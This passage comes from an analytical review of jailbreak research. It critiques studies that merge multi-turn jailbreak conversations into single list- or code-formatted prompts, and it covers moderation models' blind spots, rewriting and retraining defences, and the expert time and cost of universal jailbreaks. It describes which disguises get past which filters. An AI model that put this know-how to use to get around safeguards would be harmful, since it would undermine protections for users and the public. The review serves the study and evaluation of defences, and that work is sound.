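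A made-up example with two kinds of request comes close to the Llama result. Suppose 60 of every 100 requests succeed 95% of the time on each try, and the other 40 succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate for a single try is 61%. After three tries, nearly all of the 60 easy requests and about 11 of the 40 hard ones have succeeded, for a total of 71%. Using the average p of 0.61 in the formula gives 94%.

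The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for three runs of the conversation. The conversation succeeded 67% of the time on Llama, which would fit 67 easy requests and 33 hard ones. Three runs would then succeed about 76% of the time, more than the 70.6% for the three merged formats. Nobody measured this, and other splits would give other results, but extra tries alone could account for Llama's 3.6-point gain.

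Extra tries are a less convincing explanation for the other models than for Llama. On Llama, rerunning each failed conversation twice would have matched the best-of-three score if each rerun had about a 6% chance of succeeding. That chance would have to be about 38% on GPT-4o, 37% on GPT-4o mini and 55% on Mistral.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models make different decisions about the same request. Four small open-weight models each received 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same decision in all 20 runs.

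If conversations behave like those requests, a 6% chance per rerun is plausible but a 55% chance is not. However, Larsen used plain requests, most of which the models firmly refused. He found more variation among the requests that models were more willing to answer, so conversations that have already worked as jailbreaks may also vary more. Even so, reruns probably wouldn't explain the whole gain on Mistral and GPT-4o, where some merged formats clearly beat the conversation with a single try each.

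Larsen's findings also help show when the lack of repeat runs matters. Running each prompt once is adequate for estimating an average over 537 requests, because most of the random variation cancels out, but it is a poor way to find out which requests a model will refuse or how much a second try would help.

### Repetition as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much repeated attempts alone can raise a jailbreak's success rate. They re-examined a study that had reported a success rate of 89% for a method given 392 attempts per request and 31% for a method given one.

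They then sent Llama 2 7B Chat the requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, unaltered and without any jailbreak, and collected 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original comparison, where the methods also had about 50 tries, the best scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%.

Different judges scored the two sets of results, so a gap of five points means little. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so 83% is less alarming than it sounds. But Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-several score for a new jailbreak should show that it beats the same number of tries at a simpler attack, and this applies directly to merged prompts. For Ha and colleagues, the natural comparison would be three runs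 of the original conversation.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marked 10% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, a model that gave three safe replies to a request would be recorded as jailbroken 27% of the time.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, instead made the criterion stricter, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points, compared with a single verdict, in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tried. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so it came from borderline replies that the judge sometimes called harmful and sometimes didn't. Their tests used few prompts, but the results suggest that any best-of-three score counts as successes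 some replies that a second verdict would have rejected.

Ha and colleagues repeated their experiment on two other collections of multi-turn attacks: CoSafe, with fairly short conversations, and ATTACK_600, with long ones. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over all four models.

| Collection | Average change for one merged format | Change for best of three |
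|---|---|---|
| Human conversations | +1.8 | +11.0 |
| CoSafe | +2.6 | +14.8 |
| ATTACK_600 | +5.9 | +25.5 |

These results are more favourable to merging. Across the three collections, 22 of the 36 single-format results are higher than those for the original conversation, 12 are lower and two are equal. On Llama, where merging had reduced success with the human conversations, one format did better than the conversation on CoSafe and two did better on ATTACK_600. Still, a best-of-three score overstates the benefit of merging at least fourfold in every collection.

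The largest gains also came where rerunning the original conversation would probably have helped most. On ATTACK_600, Llama's best-of-three score was 92.2%, close to the 97.0% expected if the three attempts succeeded independently. Few of these requests were sure to fail, so a second or third run of the conversation might also have succeeded on many of them.

### Whether the conversation got a fair test

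Li and colleagues' testers wrote each message after reading the model's last reply. The released dataset omits those replies, so Ha and colleagues could only send the testers' messages, in order, to a different model. If GPT-4o answered the second message unexpectedly, the third stayed the same, whereas a live attacker would have changed it. The study therefore compares merged prompts with replayed messages, and a live conversation might have done better than either.

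*MT-JailBench* compared five automated multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. Each attack had at most ten exchanges with the target model, and three judges all had to agree that it had worked. Against GPT-4o, the two attacks that wrote each message in response to the model's last reply succeeded 67.3% and 59.8% of the time, while the three that planned their messages in advance succeeded between 17.6% and 44.7% of the time. The same two attacks did best on all four target models, but the attacks differed in other ways too, so the ability to adapt may not explain the whole gap.

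The scoring probably favoured merging in another way, because Ha and colleagues scored only the final reply in a conversation. Harmful detail from earlier replies didn't count unless the model repeated it. A merged prompt asks for everything at once, so the single reply can contain all the harmful material. An attacker would care about the total amount of harmful material, however many messages it took to get.

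Merged prompts may also work better for reasons unrelated to safety. Models also did better on Laban and Hayashi's harmless tasks when they received all the instructions at once. The same effect could explain some of the improvement on Mistral and GPT-4o.

Another bias should instead favour the conversations. Li and colleagues' conversations are in the dataset because they worked as conversations, whether or not they would also work as single prompts. It is hard to tell which of these biases is largest, and they may vary by model.

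Other comparisons of the two kinds of attack have different flaws. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts when each got one attempt. But the single prompts came from a separate attack program given the same harmful goals, and the researchers grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed. The result suggests that some conversations are more effective than some single prompts, but it doesn't show what would happen if the conversations were merged.

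Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, compared the two forms more closely by sending the same text both as one message and in pieces. Broomfield and colleagues later reported the averages from this study. Gibbs and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, which avoids the errors of an automated judge, but they had only 382 cases for eight models. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked in pieces also worked as one message, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as one message. On Claude 3 Opus, attacks sent in pieces were more successful. Ha and colleagues' results also vary between models, so neither study supports a general rule about which form is more dangerous.

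The success rates of multi-turn attacks can be as inflated as those of merged prompts. In *MT-JailBench*, one method succeeded 81.1% of the time against GPT-5 under its designers' settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges, but 45.9% of the time when it was limited to ten exchanges and could not restart. Another method's success rate barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. A third method's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

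### How much survives without the back-and-forth

Ha and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They describe their best-of-three score as an upper bound, because a real attacker may not be able to test every format. They warn that StrongREJECT can score responses too high or too low, that a different setting might need a different threshold, and that curated datasets may not represent real attacks. They recommend checking the results with human raters and other automated judges.

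The study does provide good evidence for the more modest claim that much of an attack's success survives when the model never gets to answer the earlier messages. With the human conversations, even the worst merged format kept at least 88% of the conversation's success rate on every model. Counting only replies with full marks, the worst format kept about half of the success rate on GPT-4o mini and between 63% and 89% on the other models.

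A merged prompt contains no record of the model's own cooperative replies, so such a record can't be essential to most of these multi-turn attacks. It may still help, particularly on Llama, where every merged format did worse, and in getting the most complete answers, which were less common on all four models after merging, averaged across the three formats.

Ha and colleagues also looked for tactics that depend on the conversation. They suggest that asking a model to continue after it has refused may work only over several turns, which is plausible because a merged prompt has no earlier refusal to refer to. But their evidence is very weak. Of the 18 conversations that used the tactic, one went from a high score to zero when merged, two went from zero to a high score, and ten scored highly both ways.

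It is less clear that the structure of the merged prompts mattered. Ha and colleagues argue that lists and code hide a harmful request from safeguards, but they didn't test the same messages merged into ordinary paragraphs. If those had worked equally well, the messages' content would explain the result, not their layout. Their test of a moderation model doesn't resolve this, because there too only the best-of-three score beat the conversation. They also didn't send the harmful requests in plain words, so some of the successes may have come from requests the models would have answered anyway.

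The claimed savings in effort also have limits. A merged prompt averaged 1,096 tokens, against 2,732 for a conversation including the model's replies, but an attacker who tried all three formats would use about 3,290 tokens, more than the conversation itself. Someone also had to hold the conversation first. Li and colleagues' testers took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes per success, depending on the defence, and used the model's replies to decide what to write next. Merging saves none of that work the first time. It saves effort when people reuse the attack, because they can send the finished text in one message without adapting to the model's replies.

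## Do separate moderation models catch reformatted requests?

After testing chatbots, Ha and colleagues gave the same conversations and merged prompts to Llama Guard 3 8B, an open-weight moderation model from Meta. Everything in the set was meant to be harmful, so they counted every "safe" label as a miss. Llama Guard missed 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the merged prompts, depending on the format. Merging the conversations therefore lowered the miss rate by 7.6 to 9.5 percentage points.

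Ha and colleagues nonetheless argue that lists and code hide harmful content from outside filters, and that merged prompts are more likely than conversations to evade them. Only the best-of-three score supports this. Llama Guard passed at least one of the three merged versions in 71.0% of cases, 4.9 points more than for the conversations. If its three verdicts had been unrelated, the figure would have been much higher:

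1 − (0.434 × 0.415 × 0.415) ≈ 92.5%

Llama Guard mostly gave all three versions of a request the same label, but the extra misses could still help an attacker. Resending a blocked conversation to a filter that runs without randomness always produces the same verdict, while changing the format sometimes gets it through. A simple rewording might work just as well, but the study didn't test that.

Llama Guard still missed more than half of the harmful prompts (over 300 of the 537), which is a poor result. If its misses were unrelated to GPT-4o's, using Llama Guard to screen prompts for GPT-4o would still let 40% to 50% of the merged prompts succeed, depending on the format. The test included no harmless prompts, so Llama Guard may have caught more merged prompts because it was better at detecting harm in them, or because it was more likely to flag any merged prompt, harmful or not.

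Merging doesn't make detection easier for every moderator. Broomfield and colleagues tested two filters that used GPT-4 to judge requests disguised by a word-substitution code. Both blocked every attack that was split across several messages. When the same attacks arrived as one message, a simple judge missed 14.1% of them and NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, missed 51.8%. But a split attack counted as blocked if the filter flagged any of its messages, so the filter had several chances to catch it. NeMo Guardrails also flagged 96.1% of entirely harmless conversations in the same code, so its perfect score on split attacks is weak evidence that it can recognise harmful requests. The simple judge flagged only 2.1% of those conversations, but 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained toxic words.

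### Attacks unlike the training data

Moderation models learn from examples, so they can suffer from mismatched generalisation just as chatbots do. Researchers usually test them by pooling several public collections of prompts, training on part of the pool and testing on the rest. This can hide the problem because the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates a classifier's score. He took 18 collections totalling about 105,000 prompts, trained on all but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. His classifiers were linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's system. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with the usual method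 and 0.912 on unseen collections, so the probe ranked 8.8% of such pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. On three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

Part of the reason may be that each collection has a recognisable style. Fomin trained a classifier on the same activations the probe used, and it identified which collection a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. Many of the collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising the source, without learning what makes a prompt dangerous. Seven standard remedies for this kind of shortcut improved accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

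Fomin also compared his probe with existing moderators. He tested the probe on collections it had not been trained on, using a strict threshold that kept its false positives close to LlamaGuard's.

| Moderator | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, a small attack detector | 36.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
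| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 64.7% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

The LlamaGuard row is the clearest evidence that a moderation model can be excellent at catching plain requests but poor at catching disguised ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two columns use different underlying requests and many jailbreaks add a pretext as well as a new format. But the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 68.5 points.

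Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports an even larger gap between public and new prompts. He tested ten open moderation models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

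Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that blocked nothing would have scored about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's other totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix of prompts explains very little of its drop.

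The same correction is less favourable to IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out for generalising best. It caught roughly half of the harmful prompts in both sets and mishandled about a third of the harmless ones. It was consistent mainly because it also did badly on familiar prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, the model in Ha and colleagues' test, caught only 21.8% of all harmful prompts.

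Some of the apparent misses may be defensible. Young's new prompts mostly use a professional pretext, and some are questions that an honest supplier or researcher might ask. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a filter that blocked all such questions would annoy many real users. The prompts also change the story around a request more than its layout, so the study is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks in general than about requests reformatted as lists or code.

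Young also found that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 11.1% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material requested. Many moderation models are chatbots with extra training, and that training can fail, just as safety training sometimes fails in the models they protect.

An earlier benchmark, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), was more encouraging. It found that small classifiers carried over well to new collections and beat some much more expensive defences. Fomin's results suggest why studies can disagree. When he left a collection out of training, accuracy on it was lower than the usual method gave, by only 1.2 points for one collection but 25.4 for another. A new collection can closely resemble the old ones, and a good score on it is then weak evidence that a classifier will catch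 unfamiliar attacks.

### Harmless requests in suspicious formats

A filter could catch every reformatted attack by blocking the formats themselves, but it would also block harmless requests from programmers who paste in code and people who write lists. To detect this, a test needs harmless requests in the same formats as the harmful ones.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran such a test while comparing 33 moderation systems, none of which they sell. They first tested plain requests. The best system, a version of Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. General-purpose models that the researchers simply asked to moderate did about as well, but more slowly.

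To test jailbreaks, they applied 13 techniques, including encodings, structural disguises and role play, to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and added three other collections. They labelled harmless requests as harmless regardless of the technique used. The figures below are averages over the four collections.

| System | Type | Attacks caught | Harmless wrapped requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
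| Lakera Guard | Specialised detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B | Small general model | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | General model | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, but a system that flagged 81.9% of prompts at random would catch 81.9% of attacks. Most of its success came from flagging the wrapper. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of the harmless wrapped requests, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors respond to the form of an attack more than its intent.

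Newer and larger general models improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms, and rarely by catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many attacks as Sonnet 4.5 (77.7% against 76.6%) but flagged far fewer harmless requests (14.4% against 25.6%). These false-alarm rates apply only to harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, which are presumably rare, although the study did not measure their frequency. Even a 12.5% rate would be intolerable if it applied to all traffic.

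The comparison leaves out important systems such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, because Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task and not on the jailbreaks. They ran Ministral 3B on both tests. It caught 92.9% of plain harmful requests with 1.7% false positives, so disguises lowered its detection rate and raised its false-positive rate.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, found that general models with a very simple instruction consistently outperformed five commercial moderation systems. The newer results support this for jailbreaks but no longer for plain requests. On the jailbreak test, however, the median general model took 37 times as long as the median specialised one, and the leading closed models cost ten to a hundred times as much or more. A company that wants to check every message cheaply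 therefore has a reason to choose a specialised model, even though specialised models are worse at catching disguised requests.

Checking replies avoids part of the difficulty, and the best systems in *BELLS-O* caught 94% to 96% of harmful replies. However, most of those replies came from the same uncensored model, and they were plainly worded answers to plainly worded requests, so the figures don't measure how well the systems catch attacks that also disguise the answer.

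### Rewriting the prompt in plain English

If safety training works best on plain English, a defender can convert other formats into it. Broomfield and colleagues built a filter on this idea, which they call a structure rewriting guardrail. A language model, C, turns the prompt P into a plain version with the same meaning:

P_c = C(P)

The protected chatbot, B, then answers the plain version, giving a trial reply R_c = B(P_c). A separate check decides whether R_c is a refusal. If it is, the user receives R_c. If not, the system discards R_c, and B answers the original prompt, P.

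If someone sends a table that lists a wine stain, a cotton shirt and the help wanted, the rewriter turns it into an ordinary question about removing wine from cotton, which the chatbot answers. If someone used a table to request something dangerous, the rewriter would turn it into a plainly dangerous question, which the chatbot is trained to refuse.

Broomfield and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as both rewriter and chatbot, using the two image-based attacks that had worked best against it. They also tested 180 harmless prompts disguised in the same two ways.

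| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Rewriting stopped about as many attacks as NeMo Guardrails and refused far fewer harmless prompts. The rise from 13% to 17% is only seven or eight prompts, so it's a rough estimate.

Without GPT-4o's second chance to refuse the original prompt, the rewriting step missed 14% of attacks. It could hardly have done much better, because rewriting can at best make a disguised request as safe as a plain one. In the same paper, GPT-4o gave at least partly harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests in plain text. The method extends existing safety training to more formats but doesn't fix gaps in that training.

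The paper reports no figures for the added computation or delay, but the steps imply a lot of both. For every harmless prompt, a large model has to rewrite the prompt, write a trial answer and then write the real one, and something has to check the trial answer for a refusal. That is up to three times the usual work, and the user has to wait through the first two steps before the real answer begins. Broomfield and colleagues suggest the option of detecting the refusal from the chatbot's internal activations, which would reduce the computation needed for the check. A developer could also use the procedure only for prompts in unusual formats, but would then need a way to recognise them.

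The rewriter must also understand the prompt. If it misses the harmful part, the plain version looks harmless and the chatbot answers the original. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the chatbot, which rules out the small, cheap models that companies often use as filters. Using the same model for both jobs helps, because the chatbot usually can't decode a prompt that the rewriter can't. The rewriter may still miss a prompt that the chatbot decodes, since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

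The researchers also did not test the method on lists, code or merged conversations. GPT-4o reads those much more easily than text scattered across images, so rewriting should work at least as well on them. But an attacker who knew about the rewriter could try to mislead it, since it has to read whatever the attacker writes. The test included no attacks designed to do this.

### Training on merged conversations

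The other proposal is to teach moderation models the new formats. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026), who also worked on the original merging study, trained moderation models on conversations, each of which he had merged into a single prompt. His main aim was to save computation, since a filter that rereads a long conversation processes thousands of tokens. He hoped the user's messages alone would contain enough information to judge the conversation.

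He used 779 conversations, 385 unsafe and 394 safe, with an average of 10.6 user messages each. He removed the chatbot's replies and arranged the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or code. He then trained Llama Guard, Nemotron and Qwen3Guard further on one format at a time, and tested each on 2,037 attack conversations merged in the same way. The table shows the share of attacks each moderator caught, averaged over three training runs.

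| Moderator | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim emphasises the 93.8%, which Qwen3Guard achieved while reading 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231, or 94.6% fewer. Each of the other eight combinations did worse than its moderator did with full conversations. The successful combination's baseline was exactly 54.9% in all three runs, which is surprising for three separately trained models, and its runs used different random seeds from all the others. The attack test contained no harmless conversations, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

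The claimed saving in training is larger still, at 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million, or 93 times fewer. Most of that comes from the choice of comparison. For a conversation of n turns, with U tokens in each user message and R in each reply, Kim counts the cost of full-conversation training as:

generating the replies: n(n + 1)/2 × U + n(n − 1)/2 × R

training after every turn: n(n + 1)/2 × (U + R)

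With ten turns and 100 tokens in every message, this comes to 10,000 + 11,000 = 21,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for the merged version. But a developer who already had the replies and trained once on each finished conversation would need only 2,000 tokens. The reduction in tokens when the filter is in use is more reliable, although without the replies the filter can't detect when the chatbot has started to cooperate.

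Kim tested each moderator only on formats it had been trained on. He trained some versions on a single format and others on all three together, and tested the second group on each format. With mixed training, Qwen3Guard's score on bulleted lists fell from 93.8% to 31.4%, and Nemotron's on numbered lists fell from 87.8% to 37.8%, with huge variation between runs. Mixed training should have helped if it taught the moderators to ignore layout. Sharma and colleagues had found that greater variety in the training data generally improved Anthropic's classifiers, so the problem may be that 779 conversations are too few.

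A familiar format did not ensure that Llama Guard caught attacks. On a smaller test of 195 conversations, it caught 98.0% of attacks in every format, with false positive rates of 1.1% to 2.2%. On the larger test, it caught at most about a quarter. Both tests used the same layouts, so something else about the attacks in the larger test, such as their subjects or tactics, must have made them harder to detect. Kim's method also assumes that the defender does the merging. He didn't test prompts that an attacker had already merged in a layout of their own choosing.

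### Judging content in any format

Broomfield and colleagues' idea of link safety also applies to moderators. A moderator that judges content should give a plain request and its reformatted version the same, correct label. Testing this requires harmless pairs as well as harmful ones, because a disguise can make a moderator either less or more likely to flag a request. In Fomin's test, LlamaGuard caught nearly all plain harmful requests but missed most of the disguised ones, while Lakera Guard flagged most disguised requests, even harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would make Lakera Guard look like the better judge of content, although it had mainly learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak.

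The test format also has to be new to the moderator. Fomin's method could easily be adapted to check this kind of generalisation. A developer could train a filter on lists and code, keep tables out of the training data, and then test it on harmful and harmless tables. If it did as well on those as on plain text, that would be good evidence that it had learned to classify requests regardless of layout. None of these studies included that experiment, and the commercial systems' training data is mostly secret, so outsiders can't be sure which formats are new to them.

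A moderator also has to be able to read the format. In *BELLS-O*, the median general model caught only 10.1% of harmful requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters. Two specialised detectors caught them but also flagged most of the harmless pictures. Missing such a picture does little harm if the chatbot can't read it either. The danger comes from formats that the chatbot can read but its moderator can't, and there are more of these when the moderator is small and cheap.

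## Is the effort needed to bypass safeguards rising?

Success rates don't measure how much effort it took to find an attack. The most direct evidence on effort comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing leading AI systems. The institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In one comparison, though, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

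Both tests covered only biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The institute measured how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal attack that made the model comply with a high share of forbidden requests. It expects that a novice would need far longer. It credits the improvement to extra layers of defence, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

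The comparison involves only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the rise happened "between model generations". That suggests an older and a newer model from the same company, but the institute's own report only describes them as two leading systems. If they came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect differences between them rather than a change over time.

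Each system also has only one recorded time to jailbreak. If every minute of searching had the same small chance of success, these two times would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600 (95% interval). Experts search more systematically than that, so the real uncertainty is smaller. The two times are good evidence that the second system was harder to break, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much harder.

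### Protection varies by company and subject

The same report found large differences between systems of about the same age. Some very recent models could be bypassed with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. UK AISI thinks the difference depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and on which of its models get the strongest defences.

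Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That 30-fold difference is almost as large as the difference between the two systems in the report. Some filters cover only one subject, and UK AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without hindering legitimate users. Even within a protected subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

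More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

The later figures from the institute's testing mostly concern cybersecurity. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

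Six hours is a clear improvement on the ten minutes once needed for subjects other than biology, and it suggests that strong protection has spread to cybersecurity in at least one company's models. It doesn't suggest that the effort has kept multiplying, since another 40-fold rise from 7 hours would have brought the figure to 280 hours. The closest figure is 100 hours, for the most successful attack on the exchange classifier in Anthropic's bounty programme, but those testers had different skills and a different target.

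### What an hour of expert time measures

The ten-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required the expert to develop a new attack. The time an expert needs therefore depends on what attackers already know as well as on the strength of the safeguards, and it could fall back to minutes if someone published the newer jailbreak.

The times also depend on the testers' access. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some defences so the team could test the others separately. An outsider would have none of this help and would probably take longer. But a determined group could spend months on the problem, which an institute that has to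 test many models before their release can rarely do.

Automation makes human hours even harder to interpret. In an automated search like the one UK AISI reported in February 2026, which produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, most of the human work goes into building the tool. Suppose a team spends 500 hours on a search program and then 5 hours adapting it to each of ten systems. The average is 55 hours per system, but the tenth system took only 5, and an eleventh would too. If the team shared its program, other attackers could also skip the first 500 hours.

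Even the institute's ordinary tests mix human and machine effort. The New York Times describes the institute's red team using a custom program to automatically send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused a request. Supervising such a program for six hours is a quite different kind of effort from typing prompts by hand for the same time.

A fuller measure would also count money, computing time and the number of attempts a provider could notice. These can move in different directions. For example, an attack like the institute's, which used hundreds of thousands of queries, might take little human time to repeat but be easy to spot in the logs.

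FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The testers found hundreds of such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each costing less than $300, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave.

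All four models faced the same attacks, so this is better evidence about differences between companies than a comparison of expert hours from separate tests. But the roughly 1,500 attacks came mostly from publicly available techniques, and FAR.AI left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal. Gleave therefore presents the test as a minimum standard. UK AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6 within hours, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reported in August that a universal jailbreak had got Sol to help with cyberattacks. At $200 an hour, a full day of a specialist's time would cost $1,600. That isn't directly comparable with the $14,000 figure, because UK AISI had unusual access, but someone could probably break Sol for less than $14,000.

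*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025), a follow-up to Ha and colleagues' study of merged conversations, automated the search for structured prompts by using a language model to look for new formats. The resulting prompts succeeded in 103 of 230 attempts (44.8%) on GPT-4.1. In a wider test of five models, they never succeeded on two.

*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* does not show that merged prompts have become less effective since the original study, because the two measured success differently. The original study reported success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, using best-of-three scores on older models and a success threshold of 0.25. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* set the threshold at 0.70 so that its search would have stronger and weaker prompts to choose between. Longer replies also tended to score higher, so the search may partly have favoured formats that produce long answers. Two models had no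 successful attacks. If the 2,500 attempts were split evenly, each model faced 500, and the true success rate for such prompts against those two is probably below about 0.6%. But a reply that scored 0.5 would have counted as a success in the original study and as a failure here.

### What developers report about their newer models

OpenAI tests single-prompt and conversational jailbreaks separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most robust model to date on both tests. Like OpenAI's earlier jailbreak tests, these leave out the production classifiers, so they measure progress in safety training alone.

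The single-prompt test uses a fixed set of attacks on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier GPT models. Astra refused a high proportion of them, more than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that this is expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat the older models. Astra may well be harder to jailbreak, but it would look better on this test even if it were merely different from the older models.

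OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not have done well on those just by learning patterns in the training attacker's prompts. This is a reasonable check on whether safety training carries over to new attacks, although two automated attackers from the same company may still have a lot in common.

The conversation test is harder because automated attackers read Astra's replies and change their strategy over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Repeated attempts can reveal differences between models that would look almost identical in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time, while one that resisted 99.9% would do so 90% of the time. OpenAI reports that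 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. This is stronger evidence than the fixed test because the attackers could adapt to Astra.

The size of the improvement is clearest in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore did not refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. If those tests included attacks designed against older models, the true difference is smaller.

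Anthropic's results for the version before Claude Fable 5.2 were more mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. These are ordinary safety tests more than jailbreak tests, but they show that a newer model isn't always better at refusing. Anthropic also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is consistent with the other results because a company can improve its filters while the model behind them gets slightly worse.

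Outside testers have seen faster progress in Anthropic's models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports results from 0DIN, a company that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The results still suggest that old jailbreaks stop working fairly quickly, and that attacks are now harder for people who only copy them. They don't show how long it would take to find a new jailbreak.

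### Single prompts and conversations

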